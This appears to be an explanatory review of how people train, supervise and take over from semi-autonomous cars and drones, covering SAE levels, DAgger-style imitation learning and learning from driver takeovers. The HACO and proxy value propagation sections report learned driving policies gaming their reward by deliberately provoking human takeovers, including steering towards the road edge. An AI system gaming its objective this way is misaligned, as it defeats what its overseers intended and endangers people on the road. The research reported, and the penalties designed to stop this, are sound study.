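# Human partnership with semi-autonomous cars and drones: learning from people, modelling attention and sharing control

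## The jobs people do around self-driving cars and drones

A semi-autonomous vehicle is a car or drone that controls its own motion some or all of the time but relies on a person for part of the task. That person may be in the driver's seat or at a desk in another city. They may also have done their part a year before the trip, by driving a car fitted with recording equipment to collect data for training software. By late 2026, people can buy such a car, hail one in a number of American cities, or have a drone deliver groceries, and the people these vehicles rely on differ considerably from case to case.

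### Three trips

A commuter who joins a motorway in a private car and switches on a system that steers and controls speed becomes a supervising driver. In some countries the commuter may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. If the software misses a lorry stopped in the lane, the commuter has to brake. Nobody else helps during the trip, but other people helped earlier. Demonstrators drove while the car recorded them, raters looked at clips of possible manoeuvres and marked the better one, and safety drivers, who are trained employees, sat in test cars and took the wheel when the software made a mistake.

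A robotaxi needs all of those people beforehand and several more while it is operating. The rider does none of the driving. If the car meets roadworks that are not on any map, it stops and sends a request for help over the mobile network. A remote assistant looks through its cameras and marks a path around the cones, and the car drives that path itself. A fleet supervisor puts the car into service and deals with the police if it blocks a junction. If the car breaks down, a remote driver may steer it to a depot over a wireless link, or a crew may fetch it. Riders can ask a support agent questions through a screen.

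Nobody rides in a delivery drone. A shop worker packs the order and attaches it to the drone, which takes off, follows its route and lowers the bag into a garden. A fleet supervisor (usually called a remote pilot in aviation) follows the flight on a map, often with other flights on the same screen, and can order the drone to wait, turn back or land. If the system allows manual flying, a supervisor who takes the controls becomes a remote driver. Engineers still write much flight control software by hand, so demonstrators and raters have a role only where the drone's software learns from people.

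| Role | Where the person is | Stage | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | In the vehicle, or at a drone's controls | Training | Drives or flies to produce examples for the software to copy |
| Rater | At a desk | Training and evaluation | Scores or compares recorded or simulated behaviour |
| Safety driver | In a test vehicle | Evaluation, often training too | Watches the road and intervenes when the system errs |
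| Supervising driver | In the driver's seat | Operation | Watches throughout and corrects the system |
| Fallback driver | In the driver's seat | Operation | May look away, but takes over on request |
| Remote assistant | Remote | Operation | Gives information or advice while the vehicle does the driving |
| Remote driver | Remote | Operation | Controls steering, speed and braking directly |
| Fleet supervisor | Remote | Operation | Puts vehicles into service, follows many at once and sends help |

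People most often confuse the remote assistant with the remote driver. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, distinguishes the two by who does the driving. An assistant might look at an object in the lane, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to go on, but the car still does all the steering and braking. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time and can overrule the software. Distance matters little, so someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob counts as a remote driver, whether they are standing beside the car or sitting in the back seat.

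One person can also change roles during a trip. If a car drives itself on motorways, the owner drives to the motorway, becomes a passenger on it and drives again after the exit.

### What demonstrators and raters are training

A policy is the rule that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does. Many times a second, it takes in camera images, speed and position, and outputs a steering angle and a command to brake or accelerate. Engineers write such rules by hand for parts of the task. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, and its output is nonsense before training.

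To train a network by example, a computer feeds it one recorded moment from a demonstration, such as a cyclist ahead on the right. Suppose the demonstrator steered two degrees left and the network's output was straight ahead. The computer slightly changes the network's adjustable values to reduce that difference, then moves on to the next moment, repeating the process millions of times. The resulting policy does roughly what the demonstrators did in situations like the ones they met.

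Copying teaches a system only what the examples cover, so engineers often add other signals. One is the correction a person makes by taking the wheel. Another is a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour so that the computer can adjust the policy towards higher scores. Engineers can derive this formula from raters' judgements. After training, the policy's values usually stay fixed until the next software update. A car therefore doesn't usually learn from its driver while driving, though the company may collect data from the drive and train the next version on it.

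### Who must watch and who must act

People usually describe how a car and its driver divide the work with a level from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving in all conditions in which people can drive). In September 2026, SAE International published a new edition of its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which describes more plainly what the person has to do.

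At Level 2 (partial automation), the system helps control steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must watch continually and act when needed. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under defined conditions and the person may look away, but must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 (high automation), the car also drives itself only under defined conditions, but no person needs to take over to keep the risk down.

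Level 3 is unusual because the person need not watch the driving but must be ready to take over. SAE International calls this state receptivity, and the 2021 edition compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having been watching it. After a takeover request, which SAE International terms a "request to intervene", the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the machine can no longer cope. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder unaided, but they are not Level 4 because they can't do this everywhere they might have to.

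People often misunderstand two things about the levels. A level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. It also describes the role the designers intended for the person, whatever the person actually does. If a driver reads a book while using a Level 2 system, the system is still Level 2 and the driver's role is still to supervise it.

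Levels 3 and 4 apply only in the places, weather, hours and traffic that engineers designed the system for, which SAE International calls the operational design domain. One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Another is a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. It can cross a short stretch of worn lines by using its map and the car in front, but if the lines stay faint for longer, it issues a takeover request.

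When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it or its driver should reach a safe state called a minimal risk condition. For cars, SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 taxi with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, move to the shoulder, park and call for help. But the definition also covers a car that stops in its lane, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has pointed out that the term is ambiguous. Where the car stops affects the traffic behind it and the remote staff who have to get it moving.

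Drones have no scale as settled as the one for cars. According to the robotics site RoboticLab, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency thinks there is no common understanding of autonomy and its levels in aviation or elsewhere. JARUS (2023), a group of aviation authorities that works on drone rules, published a method that assesses automation function by function. The International Organization for Standardization has a six-level scale that looks much like the one for cars, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, but it covers only flight control and was still a final draft in mid-2026.

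Part of the reason is probably that the car scale divides up a job that one person in the driver's seat used to do. Drone pilots have always been outside the aircraft, and one pilot may have several aircraft to look after. A drone's functions are also easier to automate separately. For example, a cheap camera drone holds its position in wind without help but may rely entirely on the pilot to avoid trees. A drone also can't simply stop as a car can. It has to hover, fly home or find somewhere to land, and each of those can go wrong.

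### Why better automation makes the person's job harder

Situation awareness means perceiving what is relevant, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver who has it sees brake lights three cars ahead, works out that the queue for the exit has reached the main road, and expects the van alongside to cut in. A driver who has just looked up from a film sees the same brake lights but doesn't know why the cars are braking or expect the van to cut in.

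The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had noticed the same gap in factories. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing before they controlled it. Operators who have only been monitoring an automatic system and must suddenly act lack that feel for the process, and have to work from minimal information.

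That is part of a longer argument, which starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills also fade with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target, but an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring the automatic system may have become a novice again. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than average when they are likely to have less.

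Monitoring an automated system is no easier than operating it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Having them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend does not show until it is beyond control. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

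The central difficulty with semi-autonomous vehicles is that as the automation improves, people act less often, get less practice and face harder cases when they do act. A supervising driver has less and less to notice, and a remote assistant gets only the situations that the software could not resolve.

Bainbridge studied plant operators rather than drivers, and her conclusions only partly apply to cars. Most owners of supervised cars still drive by hand in town, which maintains some of their skill, whereas a plant operator might go months without touching a valve. But plant operators were professionals whose employers could send them to a simulator, and some of their emergencies allowed minutes to think, while a car at motorway speed allows seconds. For failures that fast, Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response. Where this was impossible and the consequences of failure were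 too serious, she thought nobody should build the plant.

Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. Level 4 more or less applies that advice to cars. Level 3 fits it worst, because it excuses a person from watching but still relies on that person as the fallback. This objection is much weaker in a slow traffic jam, where a car can stop in its lane at little risk.

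### Deployment in December 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is far ahead of the other American operators. It runs about 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*) and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). On 2 December, Uber and Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, announced that they were removing the safety drivers from their Las Vegas cars. The cars had carried Uber customers with a person behind the wheel since March. They serve only downtown, set pick-up points on the Strip, and some busy shopping and entertainment areas. Riders can still reach Motional employees in Las Vegas through the app or the car's screen.

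Elsewhere, safety drivers are still at work. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California have one, according to the website Understanding Robots. In Texas, Tesla had 578 vehicles registered for the service in the autumn. At least 158 of them have no pedals or steering wheel, and the number of others that carry a human monitor is not public. Remote assistance is becoming an ordinary occupation. In August the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued guidance on how companies should train, qualify and periodically retrain remote assistants. The guidance also covers the assistants' well-being. How many vehicles each assistant can look after is contested.

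Drones now make large numbers of deliveries in a few places. Walmart made its millionth drone delivery in July, operating from 66 stores in four states, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash in-House Delivery Drones Cleared for Takeoff* (2026). American operators are still waiting for a general rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration's deadline for the rule is 7 December, and the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

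Private cars have moved towards more supervision by the driver. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading while the German makers retreat from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that worked on few roads and often switched themselves off. Liability also favours Level 2, because the driver is responsible for the car at that level, while the manufacturer is responsible at Level 3. China prohibits hands-free driving at both levels and has written mandatory standards for each. The Level 2 standard takes effect in January 2027 and the one for Levels 3 and 4 in July, as City News Service reported in *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.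 Many motorists there had trusted assisted driving enough to take their hands off the wheel or even nap.

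## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

The simplest way to teach a car to drive is behaviour cloning, which means recording people driving and training a policy to do what they did. It needs no formula for good driving, and nobody has to sit in a car that a half-trained system controls. In the 1980s the ALVINN system steered a vehicle this way, turning camera images into steering angles, and most of the methods below still begin with behaviour cloning. The policy runs into trouble when it drives by itself and reaches situations that the demonstrators never encountered.

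### Copying what people did

The gap that training reduces, between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, is called the loss. A common choice is the average squared difference over all N recorded moments, where sᵢ is what the vehicle sensed, aᵢ is what the demonstrator did and π(sᵢ) is the policy's own action:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Because of the square, a steering error of four degrees costs sixteen times as much as an error of one degree.

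This formula doesn't include lanes, pedestrians or collisions, so an error of two degrees on an empty road counts as much as the same error beside a parked lorry.

### How a small error grows

A steering command affects the next camera image, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one email has no effect on the next email. A driving policy's mistakes can therefore build on each other, which is called compounding error. If a policy drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the data has few examples of how to get back, because the demonstrators were rarely there. The next command is then less reliable than the last, and the car drifts further, into places where the data has no examples.

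*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how many mistakes a policy can make if it only copies a demonstrator. If the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. There are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and after it the policy may be wrong for all the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly T.

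With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes. If one mistake never led to another, the figure would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or one mistake in every ten runs. Real systems may make far fewer than 10 mistakes, but the number can grow with the square of T. It does in a known worst-case example that Ross and colleagues cite, where the same values of ε and T give about 4.7 mistakes.

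### DAgger

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The idea is to collect examples in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. A person drives, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
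4. The computer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in testing.

The limit on extra mistakes is now uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds combined, so it may be larger than the ε for plain copying. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, ε stays the same and the constant is ignored, the limit in the example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.1.

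If a good driver can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The guarantee is therefore weakest for errors that nobody can undo, such as swerving in front of a lorry. It also requires a number of rounds that grows with T and a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Linear controllers can meet the loss condition, but deep neural networks generally don't.

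Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track at any point. Extra laps by the human expert did not help the copying policy, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of data per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after fifteen it never fell.

### A drone in the forest

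*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) applied DAgger to a drone flying outdoors. The drone, a 420-gram Parrot quadcopter with one forward-facing camera, sent images over Wi-Fi to a computer, which returned about ten commands a second. It flew at a constant height and forward speed, so the policy only had to choose how fast to move left or right. The policy computed this sideways speed as a weighted sum of image measurements such as edges, texture and apparent motion.

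Plain copying failed here because the recordings had no examples of the hard turns the drone needed. The pilot was skilled and steered around trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The drone flew less well and ended up heading for trees at closer range than the pilot had ever allowed, where it had to turn hard to avoid them.

DAgger fills this gap, but it makes steering harder for the pilot. From the second round on, the policy flew the drone, and the computer recorded the pilot's joystick commands without acting on them. The pilot could easily choose between left and right but struggled to decide how far to turn, because pilots normally judge a turn by watching the aircraft respond. The pilot often turned too far, and a policy trained on exaggerated turns quickly gets worse. The researchers therefore added a line to the video that moved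 sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would have taken the drone.

The pilot's reaction time also caused labelling errors. When the drone suddenly veered towards a tree, the pilot corrected it late, and the computer paired the correction with the wrong image. Labelling after the flight, with the video slowed to a third of its real speed, fixed this. The data also did not include the worst situations, because the pilot had to take over or force a landing before a crash.

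After three rounds in a park with about one tree per 12 by 12 metres, the drone flew around 50 metres between failures. The pilot had flown more than 220 metres there without hitting a tree. In a thick wood with one tree per 3 by 3 metres, the drone flew about 40 metres and the pilot about 80, counting thin branches and leaves. The drone had a better camera in the wood, so the park and wood figures aren't directly comparable. Over all the flights, the drone avoided more than 680 trees in 3.4 kilometres.

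In the park, 29% of the failures came from the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone swerved around one tree, lost sight of it, turned away from the next tree and hit the first one sideways. More labels would probably not have fixed this, because the policy's commands depended almost entirely on the current image. The group's follow-up, *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014), added short-range planning.

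### Who decides when the person steps in

Asking a person to label actions without controlling the car is dangerous as well as awkward, because a half-trained policy is driving. In one variant of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the person's command or the policy's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this makes things worse for a human teacher, because the car responds to the wheel only some of the time. This feels like lag, and people change how they steer to compensate, so the labels no longer show how they would normally drive.

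In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives until the person sees it getting into trouble. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The computer keeps only the person's actions from these recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car with simulated obstacles. One driver saw a simulated road with parked cars about 30 metres apart and steered with an auxiliary wheel, while a safety driver watched the real surroundings. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the plain-copying policy had one collision and left the road six times. Judging from the published rates, the plain-copying and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the result justifies little more than further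 testing.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for a warning signal. They trained several networks on the same data and measured how much the networks' outputs disagreed, which they called doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the driver took over and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of those records. In simulation, cars that started in situations with doubt above the threshold collided about twelve times as often per metre as cars that started below it.

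HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the policy constantly and predict what it is about to do. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring applies to the person teaching the policy as much as to plant operators. Kelly and colleagues ruled the method out for situations where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help instead, based on estimates of novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement among five networks, as in Kelly's doubt measure. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish its task from its current state, with later success counting for slightly less. The risk estimate is useful because a familiar situation can still require precision, such as threading a ring over a peg.

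The supervisor sets a budget, say requests on 1% of time steps. The software then places each threshold so that only the top 1% of past situations would exceed it. In one test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the total came to nearly twice the nominal budget. Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of past situations. That makes interventions longer and rarer, for a reason that the paper's formula for the supervisor's burden makes clear:

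burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + length of each intervention)

If each switch takes 20 steps, ten interventions of 5 steps take 250 steps in total, while two interventions of 25 steps provide the same 50 steps of help in only 90.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task, the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain copying. But the person had supplied about 44 actions per successful training attempt, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so some of the gain may come from more human data.

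A study with ten people measured attention more directly. Each participant supervised three simulated robot arms at once. The study compared HG-DAgger with methods that request help, including SafeDAgger, which requests it when it predicts that its action would differ a lot from the person's, and LazyDAgger, which does the same but keeps the person in control for longer. Participants could play a card-matching game between requests, but not with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch all three arms.

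| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

A machine that requests help does not always make a person's job easier. SafeDAgger interrupted people about twice as often as they chose to step in when they monitored the robots themselves, and the robots got less done. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or their own monitoring.

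This approach may not carry over well to vehicles. The robot arms could wait their turn for help, but a car at speed cannot simply stop. The software must also detect a problem before it can send a request, so it will not send one when the policy is wrong in a scene that looks familiar and safe. Training on the road therefore needs a person watching, while requests for help suit vehicles that can stop and wait.

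### Learning from the takeover itself

DAgger and its variants treat corrections as more examples to copy. But a takeover also shows that the person rejected what the policy was about to do, and a stretch without intervention shows that the person found the policy's behaviour acceptable. Reinforcement learning can use both kinds of information.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives rewards. The computer estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. On a road, trial and error causes crashes, and it is hard to write a reward function that covers all of driving, including yielding and overtaking. The computer can instead infer the reward from people's judgements, or do without a reward and learn the values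 from moments when a person takes control.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) did this with a method called HACO. At every step, the computer stores the situation, the policy's proposed action, whether the person intervened and, if so, what the person did. If the policy proposes driving on towards a traffic cone and the person steers left, training lowers the value of driving on in that situation and raises the value of steering left. It also raises the value of earlier actions that lead to highly valued situations. A bonus for varied actions encourages the policy to explore whatever the person allows.

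This has an awkward side effect. The person's actions have high values, so the policy can raise its score by provoking takeovers. When Li and colleagues trained a version with no penalty for interventions, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos θ

An action here is a pair of numbers, for steering and acceleration, that can be drawn as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's. The penalty is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It varies with the angle, rather than being a flat 1, because people react late. By the time the person grabs the wheel, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty would punish the correction. With a flat penalty, the car learned to stay where it was.

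HACO trained in a driving simulator for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, with a person in control for 8,316 of those steps. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of runs on unfamiliar roads. A conventional reinforcement learner reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations in training, compared with 30 for HACO. A policy trained only to copy 36,000 steps of expert driving succeeded in 1% of runs. Each experiment involved only one person, and the researchers ran the versions with the altered penalties just once.

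The trained car was also overcautious, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions. The policy learned this from rescues, in which people usually brake and don't drive quite as they normally would.

Proxy value propagation, which the same research group first presented in 2023, is simpler. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, keep two stores of data. The novice buffer holds the steps where the policy drove undisturbed. The human buffer holds the takeovers, with both the person's action and the one it replaced. Training pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. For all the other steps it uses a rule with no reward in it:

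Q(s, a) should equal γ × the best Q available in the next situation

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, the value of an action leading to a situation where the best value is 1 would move towards 0.9, and the value of the action before it towards 0.81. In this way, the values from a few labelled moments spread to the hours of driving around them.

Peng and colleagues explain why standard reinforcement learning fails with the seemingly more natural reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the rejected ones. The learning rule requires the outcome of each action, but a rejected action never took effect, so the −1 can't be applied. Only the +1 remains, and the policy receives it whenever the person is driving. The policy then learns to misbehave so that the person always takes over. In a preliminary experiment, it learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

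All these methods need a person to step in repeatedly for similar mistakes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tries to reduce the number of interventions by also applying each correction to the situations the car was about to reach.

### From the simulator to a campus road

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but in *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They combined proxy value propagation with an algorithm that estimates a spread of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 distances to nearby obstacles and the next 30 points on the route. It controlled steering and acceleration, and a driver could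 take over with the wheel, the pedals or a button.

Training started from a random policy and ran for 100,000 steps at ten a second, which is about 2.8 hours of driving, although Li and colleagues report roughly two hours. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved erratically and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but not at a steady speed. Takeovers jumped around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced harder traffic, and fell again by 60,000. From 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route without help. On a route it had not trained on, it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

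The road test is good evidence that a person can teach a real vehicle a fixed route in an afternoon, but it shows little about safety because it included no competing method and the paper gives no failure rate for either route. In the simulator, the paper's method succeeded in 83% of runs and plain proxy value propagation in 80%, a difference within the variation between runs. HG-DAgger succeeded in 30%, with more than twice as much human driving. Human drivers succeeded in 97%.

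Somebody still had to watch the Tianjin vehicle throughout, but researchers have started to automate that job for robot arms. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a second program to decide when the learning policy needs help. It can leave the policy in control, guide the arm back towards a demonstrated path or run a scripted routine. At intervals it withholds help to test how good the policy has become. Across five real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, the average success rate was 89.67%, against 83.67% for a leading method that relies on a human operator. The human intervention rate fell from 54.03% to 0.77%.

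A person stayed on hand to intervene for safety. Unlike a car in traffic, the arm also had a demonstrated path to return to and worked at a bench, where a failed attempt mostly wastes time.

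## Learning from takeovers on the road

The driver on the Tianjin campus took the wheel to teach the policy. Owners of ordinary cars take over for their own reasons, and they do it so often that carmakers would like to train on the recordings. The recordings are cheap to collect and come from real traffic. They also capture the situations the policy gets into, which is the data DAgger uses to limit compounding error. However, it is hard to work out what each takeover means.

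### Why drivers take over

Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry and the driver takes over to steer around it. The policy may have failed to detect the lorry, or it may have been about to steer around it half a second later. We can't tell which from the log, because the takeover interrupted the policy. Some logs include the policy's planned path, but a policy that replans ten times a second might have changed that path.

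Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked drivers why they took over. Seventeen commuters each drove a Porsche to work for a week with a system that controlled speed but not steering, and explained each intervention aloud to a phone. They covered 4,334 kilometres and intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. Another 27.7% came from situations the system was not designed to handle, mostly give-way junctions and red lights. Only 12.3% responded to wrong information, such as a vehicle that the sensors had missed, and 2.3% were unintentional.

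The proportions would probably differ for a car that also steers, and the study counted a change to the set speed as an intervention. Still, if a company treated all these interventions as corrections of mistakes, more than half of the "corrections" in its training data would reflect driver preference instead.

Timing is a separate problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They excluded routine takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at lights, and studied the remaining 6,206. They measured time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on that vehicle when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any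 point in the previous five. In cases where the driver braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

The drivers may still have reacted promptly, because a car takes time to lose speed. But a policy that copies the recording learns to start braking when the driver did, after the gap had already begun to shrink.

### Moving the correction earlier

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such recordings before training on them. Their data came from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester took over, the car saved data from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Removing the faulty recordings left 11,162 segments containing about four million recorded moments. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers in the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacles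 for 22.3%.

The policy in these cars plans six seconds ahead. Every tenth of a second, it proposes 32 paths, each made of 60 points a tenth of a second apart, and chooses one. In ordinary training, the target for each moment is the path the car actually followed over the next six seconds. Just before a takeover, that path begins with the policy's mistake and ends with the driver's correction, so copying it teaches the policy to repeat the mistake before correcting it.

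Ren and colleagues therefore create versions of the path in which the correction comes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. If p(t) is the car's recorded position t seconds from now, measured from where it is now, and Δ is the shift, then:

new position at time t = p(t + Δ) − p(Δ)

In words, the computer skips the first Δ seconds of the recording and slides the rest back so that it starts at the car.

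As an invented example, take a car travelling at 10 metres a second towards a street cleaner 40 metres ahead. The driver takes over after three seconds and steers left. With Δ = 1 second, the formula gives:

| Time from now | Recorded position | Shifted position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m ahead, 0 m left | 10 m ahead, 0 m left |
| 2 s | 20 m ahead, 0 m left | 20 m ahead, 0 m left |
| 3 s | 30 m ahead, 0 m left | 30 m ahead, 0.5 m left |
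| 4 s | 40 m ahead, 0.5 m left | 40 m ahead, 2 m left |
| 5 s | 50 m ahead, 2 m left | 50 m ahead, 2 m left |

For example, the shifted position at 4 seconds is the recorded position at 5 seconds minus the recorded position at 1 second. This puts the car 50 − 10 = 40 metres ahead and 2 − 0 = 2 metres to the left. The car now starts to move over after two seconds instead of three, and is 2 metres to the side instead of half a metre when it reaches the street cleaner.

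The formula does not represent the road, so on a bend, a path copied from 10 metres further on starts to turn 10 metres too soon. Some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. The computer discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres a second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, but those limits are loose. It therefore adds the policy's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or squeezed copies of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this makes 134 candidates.

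A second network, the scorer, learns to rate the candidates in each scene. Its basic rule is that the candidate closest to what the car really did should score highest. In the six seconds before a takeover, this rule counts for only a tenth as much, and a preference loss works against the recorded path:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r − m))

Here r is the score of the recorded path and m is the typical score of the alternatives (the logarithm of the average of e^score). The loss is about 2.13 when r is 2 points above m and about 0.13 when r is 2 points below it. Training reduces the loss, so it lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. It doesn't treat any one alternative as correct, which is sensible because the car never drove them.

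In the last step, the computer replaces a training target only if it falls in the six seconds before a takeover and the best candidate outscores the recorded path by more than 0.1. This changed about 34% of the targets in that window. Training on the revised set then updates only the parts of the policy that propose and choose paths. When Ren and colleagues dropped both restrictions on replacing targets, the computer replaced about 78% of them and the policy did slightly worse.

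The method has no label for whether a takeover was necessary. If a driver took over unnecessarily, the hope is that one of the policy's own plans gets the highest score and the policy learns to keep driving as it did before.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the policies in 587 scenes that they had reconstructed from takeover logs not used in training. The simulator renders what the cameras and laser scanners would pick up from wherever the car goes, so the policy can depart from the original route. These are the success rates:

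| Type of scene | Number | Before | Direct imitation | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
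| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Training the policy to copy the drivers directly helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers are useful. But the car got through five fewer cut-in scenes than before and one fewer obstacle scene. These differences are small, though they are what one would expect if the policy had learned the drivers' late reactions. With revised targets, the policy succeeded in 63 more scenes than the original. In one of them, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original policy braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and almost stopped.

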